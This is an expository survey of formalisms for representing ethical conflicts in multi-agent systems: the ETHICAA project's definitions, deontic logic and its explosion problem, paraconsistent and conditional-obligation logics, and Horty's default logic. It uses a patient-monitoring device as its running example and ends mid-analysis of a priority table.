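# Formal frameworks for representing ethical conflicts in multi-agent systems

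## Ethical conflicts and what it takes to represent them

An ethical conflict is a situation in which no course of action satisfies all the ethical requirements, whether they bind one agent or several. An old example comes from the first book of Plato's *Republic*, where Cephalus says that justice is telling the truth and paying one's debts, and Socrates answers with the case of a friend who lends a weapon, goes mad and then wants it back. Computer scientists took up the subject when they began to build programs and robots that make decisions on people's behalf. Before a program can handle conflicting duties, somebody has to write them down in a formalism, that is, a language with exact rules of meaning or inference, such as a logic, a graph of arguments or a decision model. There are many formalisms, and most suit only part of the problem.

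An *agent* is a human or artificial entity that perceives, decides and acts with some independence. A scouting robot that changes course when it encounters something unexpected has that independence, unlike a washing machine that runs through the same steps every time. A *multi-agent system* is a set of agents that interact in a shared environment, possibly under a common organisation. A hospital ward with its staff, patients and monitoring devices is one example. Some of these agents have *authority* over others, meaning a recognised power to decide for, instruct or overrule them.

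A *norm* is a rule that creates an obligation, a prohibition or a permission when its condition holds, such as "if a patient's health is at risk, inform the physician". Logicians write an obligation as O(p), "it ought to be the case that p". A *value* is something that people hold to be worth promoting or protecting, such as honesty or privacy. Norms and values are only loosely related. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2015) remark in *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* that driving on the right is a norm with nothing moral about it. Philosophers also disagree about whether norms derive from values or the reverse. One school holds that lying is forbidden because it is bad, another that it is bad because it is forbidden.

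*Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) defines two more terms. A *moral rule* labels an action or a state good or bad in a given context ("lying is evil"). Moral rules alone do not settle what to do. Stealing is bad, but some philosophers accept that a starving orphan may take an apple from a supermarket. To reach that verdict, they need an *ethical principle*, a general test that selects acceptable actions based on the facts, moral rules, values and consequences. Examples include Kant's categorical imperative and the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm that the agent foresees but does not intend.

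### Four places where conflicts arise

Both reports belong to ETHICAA (Ethics and Autonomous Agents), a French research project that started in January 2014 and was to run for 48 months. The French national research agency, ANR, contributed 993,788 euros. According to ANR's project page, *Ethics and Autonomous Agents*, the project aimed to define what an autonomous entity would have to be to manage ethical conflicts, both alone and among other agents.

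The project's first papers describe four kinds of ethical conflict, which can overlap. According to *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2014), a conflict can arise within one agent, for example when its ethical rules are inconsistent; between an agent and the ethical principles of the system it belongs to, as when individual and common welfare diverge; between an agent and a human operator or user, when they disagree about a decision; or among several agents, including humans, whose goals clash. An operator is a professional who runs the artificial agent, while a user relies on it without knowing how it works.

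In *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems*, the same team (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) sorted earlier work into three groups. Some researchers recommended rules for designers to build in, but a machine often cannot tell whether such a rule applies. For example, the law of war requires soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians, and automatic perception is bad at that. Others gave agents the means to reason about ethics, but each time within a single paradigm (norms, rights or consequences). A third group built tools that explain a conflict to a human and leave the decision to them. The team concluded that there was "no generic approach" covering different ways of managing ethical conflicts across different kinds of interaction. Their survey is about a page long and describes the field as of 2014.

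ETHICAA's definition of an ethical conflict is narrower than the one given at the start. In the 2015 roadmap, Boissier and colleagues require that several autonomous agents be involved and that they may deprive at least one human being of privacy or dignity. But in two of the project's recurring cases, a car facing a collision and a drone that must crash somewhere, people's lives are at stake. Neither "privacy" nor "dignity" describes this very well, a problem the wider definition avoids.

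### The monitoring-agent case

Another of the project's cases is more useful because it combines so many kinds of requirement. An artificial agent monitors a diabetic patient and reports the patient's diet and state of health to a physician elsewhere, who can then give advice. One day the patient tells the device that he or she wants to eat some sweets, just this once. Should the device report this, lie for the patient, or lie to the physician but warn the patient? Boissier and colleagues describe a conflict between the patient's dignity, by which they mean the right to behave as one wants, and the purpose for which engineers built the device. They add that somebody bought the device to monitor the patient's health, so a device that reports is doing what the contract provides for. If it stays silent and the patient falls ill, its silence is part of the explanation, and it is unclear who is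 responsible.

The project's story has several versions. In the 2014 version, the patient wants privacy after the device has detected risky behaviour. In the 2017 report, the patient asks the device not to inform the physician, and the device can tell the patient that it will keep the secret. The following case combines the two. The patient has eaten sweets, which is a risk, and has asked the device to keep this from the physician. Let *t* stand for "the device tells the physician". The duty to protect the patient's health yields O(*t*), the duty to keep a confidence yields O(¬*t*), and the device can satisfy only one of them.

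Small changes to the story move the conflict to each of the four places on ETHICAA's list:

- *Inside one agent.* The manufacturer has given the device two rules: report every risk to health, and keep secret whatever the patient confides. Once the patient has eaten the sweets and asked for silence, both rules apply.
- *Between an agent and its system.* The device now has only the rule of confidence, but it belongs to a hospital network whose policy obliges every device to report risks, because the staff rely on complete records to look after all their patients.
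- *Between an agent and a human operator or user.* The device's rules, taken together, favour telling the physician. The patient, who is its user, orders it not to.
- *Among several agents.* The device has no rule on the matter and merely passes on messages. The patient wants silence, the physician wants the full record, and no message serves both.

In all four versions, the available actions are to tell or not to tell, but the versions differ in who holds each requirement and what makes it binding. O(*t*) and O(¬*t*) alone don't capture these differences, which matter in practice because each version needs a different remedy. A manufacturer can rank two rules by priority, and a hospital can amend its policy. When the patient gives the device an order, someone has to know whether the patient has the authority to give it. If the conflict is between the patient and the physician, reordering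 the device's rules won't settle what they owe each other.

### What counts as a conflict

The list of places does not define conflict. In the roadmap, Boissier and colleagues compare several general definitions of conflict from multi-agent systems research, none specific to ethics.

Castelfranchi and Falcone proposed in 2000 that two agents are in conflict when they have at least two contradictory goals, are aware of the contradiction and have to make a choice. This definition reduces every conflict to a clash of goals. To fit disagreements about facts into it, Castelfranchi and Falcone add the goal that all the agents should have coherent beliefs, which two agents fail to reach when they believe different things. To fit in competition for a resource, they give one agent the goal that the other's goal should fail.

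The awareness condition is doubtful. Castelfranchi (2015) himself asks, in *The cognition of conflict*, whether there are "objective conflicts the agents are not aware of". The monitoring case suggests that there are. Suppose the physician assumes the reports are complete, but the patient has privately asked the device to leave things out. The physician's purpose and the patient's wish already conflict, but the physician doesn't know this and is about to give advice based on a false record. An ethical conflict can be worse because it goes unnoticed. The word "goal" is also a problem, because a nurse can owe a patient confidentiality without any desire to keep it. Adding the goal of fulfilling all one's duties could repair the definition again, but the formalism would then no longer separate what an agent wants from what it ought to do, and ethical conflicts are often between the two.

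Dehais and Pasquier, also in 2000, generalised the idea. They start from propositions that the agents hold: goals, needs for resources, beliefs, rules, physical constraints. Some of these propositions are about how the others must relate, and they call them *crucial*. The propositions of all the agents together form a *context*. If N is the set of ordinary propositions in the context and K the set of crucial ones, then

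the context is a conflict if and only if at least one *k* in K comes out false, given N.

Suppose N contains "the patient wants ¬*t*" and "the physician wants *t*". If K contains "the agents' goals are consistent with one another", that proposition is false and the patient and physician are in conflict. If K contains only "no two agents need the same radio channel", they are not in conflict. Boissier and colleagues point out that a modeller may even make it crucial that the agents' beliefs and goals be *in*consistent, in which case a patient and a physician who agree about everything would be in conflict.

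So the definition covers every conflict only because the modeller lists in K what counts as one. Boissier and colleagues call this generality both its strength and its limit. The definition gives an exact procedure for checking a situation against what matters, but it does not specify what matters. This omission is harmless for a shared radio channel, since engineers agree that two devices cannot transmit on it at once. But it leaves out the whole difficulty in the case of the patient's secret, where the patient and the physician would argue about whether a broken confidence belongs in K.

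Pizziol (2013) defines a conflict as the execution of actions that are incoherent in one of three ways, and illustrates each with an example from flying. In a *logical* conflict, two agents agree on the facts but have contradictory goals. Both believe the aircraft is at 4,000 feet, but one wants to climb to 6,000 and the other wants to descend to 2,000. In a *knowledge* conflict, they have the same goal but disagree about the facts. Both want to be at 5,000 feet, but one estimates the present altitude at 6,000 and the other at 4,000, so one pushes down while the other pulls up. In a *resource* conflict, they compete for something they cannot share, such as the same control surfaces on the wings.

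The distinction between goals and knowledge carries over well to ethics. If the patient and the device agree that only dangerous lapses should reach the physician, but differ on whether two sweets are dangerous, they have a knowledge conflict, which a blood test may resolve. If they agree on the danger and still want different things, a blood test won't resolve the conflict. Two features of Pizziol's account fit ethics less well. Its examples all involve two agents, so a single device with two incompatible rules has no obvious place among them. It also takes a conflict to consist in *executing* incoherent actions, whereas the device in the monitoring case faces a conflict before it has done anything.

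The roadmap also mentions Hannebauer's definition, in which a conflict arises when one agent's requirements are incompatible with those of others. If we remove the restriction to several agents and count only ethical requirements, this comes close to the definition at the start of this section. It does not require awareness or action, and it does not turn duties into goals. But someone still has to say which requirements are ethical, a problem that is especially clear in Dehais and Pasquier's version.

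### Two meanings of "dilemma"

Not every ethical conflict is a dilemma, and the 2017 report by Boissier and colleagues uses the word "dilemma" in two ways. They formally define a dilemma as a choice between two options that cannot both be carried out, where ethical reasons support each and either will bring some regret. In the next sentence, they say they will treat a dilemma as a choice for which an ethical principle cannot indicate the best option.

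A choice can be a dilemma in one usage but not in the other. If the device follows a principle that always ranks health above privacy, the choice is still a dilemma by the formal definition, because there are ethical reasons on both sides and keeping the secret still counts for something. It is not a dilemma in the second usage, because the principle ranks the options. If the device instead has to alert one of two equally competent physicians, both approved by the patient, a principle based only on the patient's health cannot rank one above the other. That choice is a dilemma in the second usage but not by the formal definition, since nobody would regret either option. The second usage also depends on the principle, so replacing the principle may remove the dilemma even if the patient's situation stays the same.

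In a stricter sense, a dilemma is an ethical conflict in which no requirement overrides the others, so every option violates a requirement that still applies. Moral philosophers have long disputed whether such dilemmas exist, and the dispute causes the most formal problems in deontic logic, the logic of obligation.

### Representing, detecting, resolving

The ETHICAA papers separate three tasks, which are representing ethical principles and situations, detecting conflicts among them, and managing those conflicts. In 2014, Belloni and colleagues planned to score their system by the share of known conflicts it detected, by how far it strayed from its goal after managing a conflict and which principles it infringed in the process, and by how well it explained its decisions, as judged by human experts. Detection depends on representation, because a program can detect a conflict only if its designers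 have given it the terms to state one. Measuring the share detected also requires someone to list the known conflicts beforehand.

Resolving a conflict goes beyond representing it and is sometimes unnecessary. Boissier and colleagues list options including dropping a goal, adopting a new one, giving up a crucial proposition and not solving the conflict at all. They cite Galliers, who noted in 1990 that it can be important to maintain a conflict. The device might do well to tell both people that it has received incompatible instructions, and wait. Conversely, a system can resolve a conflict that it never represents. If it gives every option a single score and always takes the highest, it reaches a decision each time but keeps no record of the requirement it overrode.

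Boissier and colleagues argue that an artificial agent always decides by a model and a criterion, so a choice that looks agonising is only a calculation for the agent. They call this a "false ethical dilemma". A true dilemma lies outside the model. Either the model cannot identify the situation (it has no measure of a patient's suffering, for example), or it treats two options as equal that an observer would call different. In their example, a trading program adds financial gain and the ethical quality of the products into one expected utility, so a lucrative investment in something disreputable may receive the same utility as a modestly profitable one in something decent.

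This suggests a test of adequacy for any formalism. If two situations differ ethically, a modeller must be able to describe them differently in it. Formally, if *f*(*s*) is the description of a situation *s*, the test requires that *f*(*s*) ≠ *f*(*s*′) whenever *s* and *s*′ differ ethically. A formalism may also record differences that turn out not to matter. Passing the test does not make a formalism useful. A language with a separate name for every situation would pass, but nothing would follow from the names. People must judge which situations differ ethically, because the formalism cannot determine this. They sometimes disagree, and it is then safer to have a way to mark the difference.

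The monitoring case provides pairs of situations for testing a formalism. In one of the 2017 models, if the patient has eaten the sweets, the device should inform the physician and not promise secrecy. If the patient has asked for secrecy but has not eaten the sweets, the device may promise secrecy and stay silent, inform the physician and make no promise, or do neither. The formalism therefore needs to represent whether the patient has eaten the sweets, since this changes which actions are acceptable.

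Another model from the same report fails to distinguish a different pair of cases. It contains three values (the patient's autonomy, the patient's health and a ban on lying) and three options. Doing nothing betrays health and honesty, since the device conceals the matter from the physician. Warning only the patient betrays autonomy and honesty. Telling the physician betrays none of the values, so it ranks best. Boissier and colleagues then notice that the device has gone behind the patient's back, and they ask whether the ban on lying should also apply between the device and the patient. Because the model doesn't apply it there, reporting openly and reporting in secret both leave all three values intact, although most patients would say that there is a difference.

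## Deontic logic and obligations that cannot all be met

Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic, the logic of obligation, a branch of symbolic logic in 1951. Most later work starts from a revised version of his system called standard deontic logic. This version cannot represent the monitoring case consistently, because it treats O(*t*) and O(¬*t*) as contradictory.

### Standard deontic logic

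The language consists of sentence letters, the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and the operator O. An action is forbidden if O(¬*p*) holds and permitted if O(¬*p*) does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the system these axioms and rules:

- Every tautology of propositional logic is a theorem.
- *Axiom K:* O(*p* → *q*) → (O(*p*) → O(*q*)).
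- *Axiom D:* O(*p*) → ¬O(¬*p*). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- *Modus ponens:* from *p* and *p* → *q*, infer *q*.
- *Necessitation:* if *p* is a theorem, so is O(*p*).

Necessitation looks odd because it makes it obligatory that it either rains or does not rain. Few logicians defend it on its merits, but it is kept because it places the system among the normal modal logics, which are well studied. Together with K, it also yields two principles that matter below. *Inheritance* is the principle that whatever an obligation logically implies is also obligatory: if *p* → *q* is a theorem, so is O(*p*) → O(*q*). *Aggregation* is the principle that two obligations combine into one: O(*p*) ∧ O(*q*) → O(*p* ∧ *q*).

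The semantics defines O using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to each world, the acceptable worlds are those where everything obligatory gets done. O(*p*) is true at a world if *p* holds in every world acceptable relative to it. The semantics also requires that each world have at least one acceptable world relative to it.

This condition rules out conflicts. Suppose O(*t*) is true, so that the device tells the physician in every acceptable world. Let *j* be one of these worlds. If O(¬*t*) were also true, the device would both tell and not tell the physician in *j*. This is impossible, so O(¬*t*) is false, as axiom D requires.

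### Why deleting the axiom is not enough

The obvious repair is to delete D, which allows for situations in which no world is acceptable. But the two obligations together then make every statement *q* obligatory, including "the device deletes the patient's records".

1. *t* → (¬*t* → *q*) is a tautology, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence.
2. O(*t* → (¬*t* → *q*)), by necessitation.
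3. O(*t*) → O(¬*t* → *q*), by K.
4. O(¬*t* → *q*), from line 3 and O(*t*).
5. O(¬*t*) → O(*q*), by K.
6. O(*q*), from line 5 and O(¬*t*).

Logicians call this *deontic explosion*. *t* and ¬*t* can both hold in every acceptable world only if there are no acceptable worlds, and then any *q* trivially holds in all of them. The weakened logic therefore fails the test of adequacy from the previous section. A defence attorney who must keep a client's confidence and also tell the court about the client's perjury is in a different predicament from the device, but the logic makes everything obligatory in both cases.

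### When circumstances make obligations incompatible

Often neither obligation is the negation of the other. Suppose the device looks after two patients, both in danger, and has enough battery for one more alert. Let *A* be alerting the physician about one patient and *B* alerting the physician about the other. Nothing in logic prevents *A* ∧ *B*, only the battery does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* derives a contradiction from such cases by way of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Writing C for "the agent can":

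1. O(*A*) and O(*B*).
2. ¬C(*A* ∧ *B*), because of the battery.
3. O(*A*) ∧ O(*B*) → O(*A* ∧ *B*), by aggregation.
4. O(*A* ∧ *B*), from lines 1 and 3.
5. O(*A* ∧ *B*) → C(*A* ∧ *B*), because "ought" implies "can".
6. C(*A* ∧ *B*), from lines 4 and 5, which contradicts line 2.

The argument from aggregation and "ought implies can" does not use axiom D. A second argument uses D and leaves out "ought implies can". If the device cannot send both alerts, sending *B* makes it physically necessary that it does not send *A*. If inheritance covers physical as well as logical necessity, O(*B*) then implies O(¬*A*), which D does not allow alongside O(*A*). Anyone who thinks both alerts are really obligatory must therefore reject aggregation or "ought implies can" to block the first argument, and D or the extended inheritance principle to block the second.

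The device's rulebook may still be consistent. In 1980, Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. "Report every risk" and "keep every confidence" are consistent by this definition, since there are possible worlds where no patient ever confides a risk. But this consistency doesn't help the device choose between the two rules once a patient has confided one.

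### Do genuine dilemmas exist?

Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that a good moral theory leaves no genuine dilemmas, meaning conflicts in which neither requirement overrides the other. Opponents of dilemmas argue that a theory that demands two incompatible actions fails to guide anyone. Many add that the principles in the derivations above are true by the meaning of "ought", so they reject the possibility of dilemmas rather than the principles.

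Defenders of standard deontic logic need not deny that duties clash. Ross distinguished prima facie obligations, which hold unless something stronger defeats them, from what an agent ought to do all things considered. Someone who misses lunch with a friend to rush a choking child to hospital had a prima facie obligation to turn up, but the child's need defeated it. On this view, standard deontic logic covers only all-things-considered obligations and rightly excludes conflicts among them. However, it then cannot represent the defeated obligations or determine which ones they are.

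Overriding can't settle the case of the two patients, because one rule generates both duties and a rule does not override itself. The standard example of such a conflict is from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will die and threatens to kill both if she refuses. Opponents answer that the obligation is disjunctive, O(*A* ∨ *B*), and requires only saving one or the other. This seems right for a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers. It works badly for the patient's secret, because the obligation there is O(*t* ∨ ¬*t*), a theorem of standard deontic logic, and the device satisfies it whatever it does. If health and confidentiality weigh the same, the disjunctive answer implies that the device owes neither a report nor silence.

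Examples of apparent dilemmas prove little, because a person may not know which duty prevails even when one does. Bernard Williams (in 1965) and Marcus instead defended dilemmas by pointing to the remorse that remains after the choice. Sartre described a student in occupied France torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. According to the argument, he will rightly feel remorse whichever he chooses, and remorse is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong. He therefore does wrong either way, so the dilemma is genuine.

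According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, and Earl Conee (1982) rejected the argument on the grounds that it begs the question. Remorse and regret can feel the same, but remorse includes the belief that one has done wrong. An army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic bitterly regrets the pain without believing that she did wrong. The student should certainly feel something, but insisting that he feel remorse assumes that he acted wrongly, which the argument was supposed to establish.

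Other critics argue that guilt and amends can be appropriate even without wrongdoing. Ross thought that a person who breaks a trivial promise to help someone in need should still make it up to the promisee. A driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child whose sled shoots into the road will probably feel guilty, and we would think it strange if he didn't.

These replies show that the argument from remorse is not a proof, but they leave the duty to make amends standing.

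Whichever side is right, a device that has told the physician ought to let the patient know. Designers also still need a logic that can describe conflicting instructions without exploding, because manufacturers and hospitals do issue them.

### Limiting how obligations combine

Robaldo and Pozzato's *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) adopts three requirements for a better logic from a 2013 survey by the logician Lou Goble. The logic must treat conflicts as consistent, prevent them from causing explosion, and still explain why some everyday arguments seem valid. The usual test is an argument by John Horty: Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative service, Smith ought not to fight, so Smith ought to perform alternative service. In the device example, let *n* be "the device tells the nurse". We want to derive O(*n*) from O(*t* ∨ *n*) and O(¬*t*).

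One family of logics rejects aggregation. *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic* (Goble 2003) describes one such logic, P, whose semantics ranks worlds by value without assuming that any world is best. Worlds where the device tells and worlds where it stays silent may not be comparable, so O(*t*) and O(¬*t*) can both be true. O(*t* ∧ ¬*t*) does not follow, and "ought implies can" still holds. P must also reject axiom K, because K and inheritance together imply aggregation. Horty's argument fails in P because it combines two obligations before drawing its conclusion, so a device running on P would not work out that it should tell the nurse.

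Bas van Fraassen had sketched a middle way in 1973. His semantics gives each world a score, which is the set of commands in force that are fulfilled there. O(*A*) is true if some world where *A* holds has a score that is not a subset of the score of any world where *A* is false. Suppose the commands are *t*, ¬*t* and *w*, "the device warns the patient". The best worlds where *t* holds score {*t*, *w*}, and the best worlds where it is false score {¬*t*, *w*}. Neither set includes the other, so O(*t*) and O(¬*t*) are both true, as is O(*w*). O(*t* ∧ ¬*t*) is false, since no world fulfils both commands, and deleting the records is not obligatory, since worlds without the deletion score just as well. If the commands are *t* ∨ *n* and ¬*t*, O(*n*) is true, as it should be.

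A rule that combines two obligations whenever they are jointly consistent brings back explosion, a paradox that van der Torre and Tan analyse. Inheritance turns O(*t*) into O(*t* ∨ *q*). Since *t* ∨ *q* is consistent with ¬*t*, the rule combines O(*t* ∨ *q*) with O(¬*t*) to give O(*q* ∧ ¬*t*), and inheritance then gives O(*q*). Their remedy is to do all the combining before any weakening. It works, but Goble asked what intuition about conflicts this order reflects, and Robaldo and Pozzato find no answer. Scores avoid the problem differently, because they count only commands that somebody gave, and nobody commanded *t* ∨ *q*. To use them, the modeller has to keep a list of the commands as well as the obligations that follow from them.

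### Restricting inheritance

Inheritance was under suspicion before anyone blamed it for explosion. Alf Ross pointed out in 1941 that it turns a duty to mail a letter into a duty to mail it or burn it. Goble's DPM logics let an obligation pass to its consequences only if it is unconflicted. If *A* → *B* is a theorem, then

¬O(¬*A*) → (O(*A*) → O(*B*)).

In the monitoring case O(¬*t*) holds, so nothing follows from O(*t*) by this rule, and the explosion stops. Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus discuss two versions. DPM.1 keeps full aggregation, so it still follows that the device ought to both tell and not tell, which is impossible. DPM.2 also restricts aggregation, which blocks that conclusion. In both versions, the modeller must supply extra premises. For example, O(*n*) follows from O(*t* ∨ *n*) and O(¬*t*) only if the modeller has added that telling the nurse alone is permitted.

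Another of Goble's logics, BDL, keeps aggregation and makes Horty's argument an axiom: O(*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ O(¬*q*) → O(*p*). It allows inheritance from a conjunction to its parts but restricts the replacement of equivalent sentences. The restriction is necessary because *t* is classically equivalent to *t* ∧ (*t* ∨ *q*). With unrestricted replacement, O(*t*) would give O(*t* ∨ *q*), and O(¬*t*) would then give O(*q*). Of the twelve revised axiom systems in Goble's survey, only BDL and a close variant meet all three requirements. Like DPM.1, however, BDL implies that the device ought to do the impossible.

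### Changing negation

Paraconsistent logics keep the principles about obligation and change the logic underneath, so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. Newton da Costa and Walter Carnielli built the first paraconsistent deontic logic in 1986. Vaz and Coniglio (2025), in *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFI's*, supply a semantics for it and for a whole hierarchy of progressively weaker relatives. "LFI" stands for logic of formal inconsistency, a paraconsistent logic with an operator ∘ that marks a sentence as behaving classically. In their basic system, contradictions explode only for marked sentences:

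∘*p* → (*p* → (¬*p* → *q*)).

Each world gives a sentence a pair of values, one for the sentence and one for its negation. The pair (1, 0) means that only the sentence is true, (0, 1) that only its negation is, and (1, 1) that both are. If *t* has the value (1, 1) in every acceptable world, O(*t*) and O(¬*t*) are both true, but O(*q*) can still be false.

It is hard to say what such a world would be like. A device either sends a message or it doesn't, so a modeller would want to mark *t* as classical. But if ∘*t* holds in every acceptable world, the explosion returns, so the logic can represent the device's conflict without explosion only if *t* is not treated as classical in all of those worlds.

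Vaz and Coniglio draw a related distinction between conflicts, based on the strength of the negation involved. The 1986 system tolerates O(*p*) together with O(¬*p*), but explodes if the prohibition uses a stronger, classical negation. They compare the tolerated conflicts to a minor dilemma, such as missing a class to hear a favourite band, and say the system cannot accommodate Sophie's dilemma. Systems higher in the hierarchy are weaker and so tolerate stronger conflicts. However, the stakes do not seem to depend on the kind of negation, since not telling the physician is the same omission whether the patient has eaten two sweets or is about to fall into a coma. Vaz and Coniglio leave open whether the distinction matters in actual situations.

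The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that all three families lose harmless inferences. Suppose the device ought to warn the patient, and ought to record the warning if it gives one. Neither duty is involved in the conflict over *t*, so it should follow that the device ought to record a warning. This conclusion cannot be derived in P, and deriving it in DPM requires an added permission. The objection does not hold for Vaz and Coniglio's systems, which keep axiom K. Adaptive logics meet the objection by applying the standard rules to all obligations except those that turn out to conflict, but adding a premise can then invalidate an earlier conclusion.

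### Duties that arise from violations

Once the device has told the physician, it ought to apologise to the patient. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic cannot express duties of this kind. His example was a man who ought to help his neighbours, and ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, but ought not to if he stays at home. The device's version, with *a* for "the device apologises", has four premises:

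1. The device ought not to tell the physician: O(¬*t*).
2. It ought to be that if it does not tell, it does not apologise: O(¬*t* → ¬*a*).
3. If it tells, it ought to apologise: *t* → O(*a*).
4. It tells: *t*.

Premises 1 and 2 give O(¬*a*) by K, premises 3 and 4 give O(*a*), and these contradict each other under axiom D. Yet the story is coherent. Rewriting premise 3 as O(*t* → *a*) removes the contradiction, but that formula already follows from O(¬*t*), as does O(*t* → *q*) for any *q*. Under this reading, the device would be just as obliged to delete the records after telling as it would be to apologise. Rewriting premise 2 as ¬*t* → O(¬*a*) makes it follow from *t* alone.

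Most logicians now use a two-place operator, O(*a* | *t*), read as "given *t*, it ought to be that *a*". They disagree about when such a conditional yields a plain obligation. *Factual detachment* infers O(*a*) from O(*a* | *t*) and the fact *t*. *Deontic detachment* infers O(¬*a*) from O(¬*a* | ¬*t*) and the obligation O(¬*t*). Accepting both without restriction restores the contradiction. Factual detachment suits the apology, but it seems more doubtful in James Forrester's 1984 example, in which Doe ought to kill his mother gently if he kills her. From that conditional and the fact that Doe will kill her, factual detachment infers that he has a plain obligation to kill her gently.

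The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* includes solutions based on time. These work well for the device, because its duty of silence applies before the message goes out and the apology comes after, but poorly for Doe, because the killing and its gentleness happen at the same time.

Coniglio and Peron, in *A Paraconsistentist Approach to Chisholm's Paradox*, apply paraconsistent logics, in which the clash between O(*a*) and O(¬*a*) does not make every formula derivable. Vaz and Maruchi, in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, argue that such solutions work formally but are philosophically misdirected, because the paradox does not rest on inconsistent obligations. That seems right for the device, which has no duty to withhold an apology once it has told. Conditional obligations also work well for duties that arise after a conflict. O(*a* | *t*)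 can be combined with a duty to urge the patient to call the physician if the device stays silent, and neither formula implies that the device did wrong.

### Marking conflicts instead of merely tolerating them

A logic that allows obligations to conflict without contradiction may also provide no way to detect the conflict. Robaldo and Pozzato complain that almost all the logics Goble surveyed fail to distinguish conflicts from other consistent sets of statements, although someone drafting a law would want to know about a conflict. Their remedy is a computational ontology, a machine-readable vocabulary with inference rules, written in standard web data formats.

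Robaldo and Pozzato distinguish conflicts from contradictions. "Yoof is a dog and Yoof is a cat" is a contradiction, since nothing is both. "Leave the building" and "do not leave the building" conflict, but both can be in force when there is a fire inside and a sandstorm outside. Following the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, Robaldo and Pozzato say that two deontic statements conflict if complying with one entails violating, or not permitting, the other. They call a conflict irresolvable if neither statement overrides the other.

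The definition also covers conflicts between permissions and prohibitions. Suppose the hospital permits the device to tell the physician, but a duty of confidence forbids this. The device can comply by staying silent, but it violates the prohibition if it uses the permission. The definition also covers partial conflicts, such as a duty to pay in cash and a duty to pay by card. To detect these, the ontology represents an action together with its agent, object and instrument, which a single letter like *t* cannot do.

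In the monitoring case, telling and silence would be two events, both labelled obligatory and linked by a relation called "not". The ontology's rules infer that telling, being obligatory, is permitted, and hence that silence is not obligatory. The data then contain both the statement that silence is obligatory and its denial. This does not cause explosion, because Robaldo and Pozzato leave out the rule that infers "*A* or *B*" from *A*. They also leave it out because a program applying it would go on adding statements forever.

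They also reject "ought implies can". In their example, a parking meter takes only cash, and a new law prohibits paying in cash. A driver who parks there must violate either the prohibition or the duty to pay, and should not be sanctioned. By the same reasoning, the device with the flat battery violates a duty to one of its two patients but is not to blame. An opponent of dilemmas would reply that a duty nobody could have fulfilled, and whose violation deserves no sanction, was not an all-things-considered duty.

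Robaldo and Pozzato want to alert legislators to conflicts so that they can amend the law. But the device has to respond to the physician before the law is amended, so it needs a way to determine which of its norms to override.

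## Rules with exceptions and priorities

W. D. Ross thought that duties constantly conflict and that no single principle settles the conflicts. He recognised five basic duties: to keep promises, to repair one's wrongs, to return favours, to promote the general good and not to harm others. These are prima facie obligations, which means that a weightier consideration can defeat them. Ross disliked the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests that the defeated duty was an illusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he thought the considerations behind these duties were objective facts of the situation.

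Ross also compared the weights of these duties. Not harming people generally matters more than benefiting them, and only a substantial gain in general good justifies breaking a promise. These comparisons do not settle the monitoring case, because there is something like a promise on each side. The device may have accepted the patient's confidence, but its makers have also undertaken to report risks. For such cases Ross, in *What Makes Right Actions Right*, recommended studying the situation until one forms "the considered opinion (it is never more)" that one duty is more incumbent than the others. A programmer needs something more definite. Logicians have kept Ross's idea that duties hold unless something overrides them, but have replaced the considered opinion with explicit priorities.

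### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

In classical logic, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Reasoning is *nonmonotonic* if new information can remove one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives medical diagnosis as an example. Reasoning about duties is also nonmonotonic. A device whose only information is that a patient is at risk concludes that it should tell the physician, but it may have to withdraw this conclusion when it is told that the patient has asked for secrecy.

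Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) handles such cases with *default rules*. A default *a* ⇒ *x* lets an agent conclude *x* from *a* unless its other conclusions rule *x* out. In 1994 John Horty proposed treating the norms in a moral dilemma as defaults, and he later developed this idea into a general theory of reasons in *Reasons as Defaults*. Thomason (2012) explains in a review of the book that a reason is the premise of a default that the agent uses. The risk to the patient is a reason to tell the physician because a default leads from one to the other.

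Horty's theory starts from a set *W* of facts, a set of defaults and a priority ordering, where *d* < *d*′ means that *d*′ has priority. A *scenario* is a set of defaults that the agent might rely on. Relative to a scenario *S*, a default *a* ⇒ *x* is

- *triggered* if *W* and the conclusions of *S* together imply *a*;
- *conflicted* if *W* and the conclusions of *S* together imply ¬*x*;
- *defeated* if there is a triggered default with higher priority whose conclusion, together with *W*, implies ¬*x*.

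A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. Horty also excludes scenarios in which a default supports itself circularly. An *extension* consists of everything that follows from *W* and the conclusions of a stable scenario.

In the monitoring case, let *r* be "the patient's health is at risk" and *s* be "the patient has asked for secrecy". Both are facts. The report rule is *r* ⇒ *t* and the secrecy rule is *s* ⇒ ¬*t*. There are four scenarios to check.

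| Rules the device relies on | No priority | Report rule has priority |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Unstable: both rules are triggered and nothing blocks them | Unstable: nothing blocks the report rule |
| Report rule | Stable | Stable |
| Secrecy rule | Stable | Unstable: the report rule defeats it |
| Both | Unstable: their conclusions contradict each other | Unstable, for the same reason |

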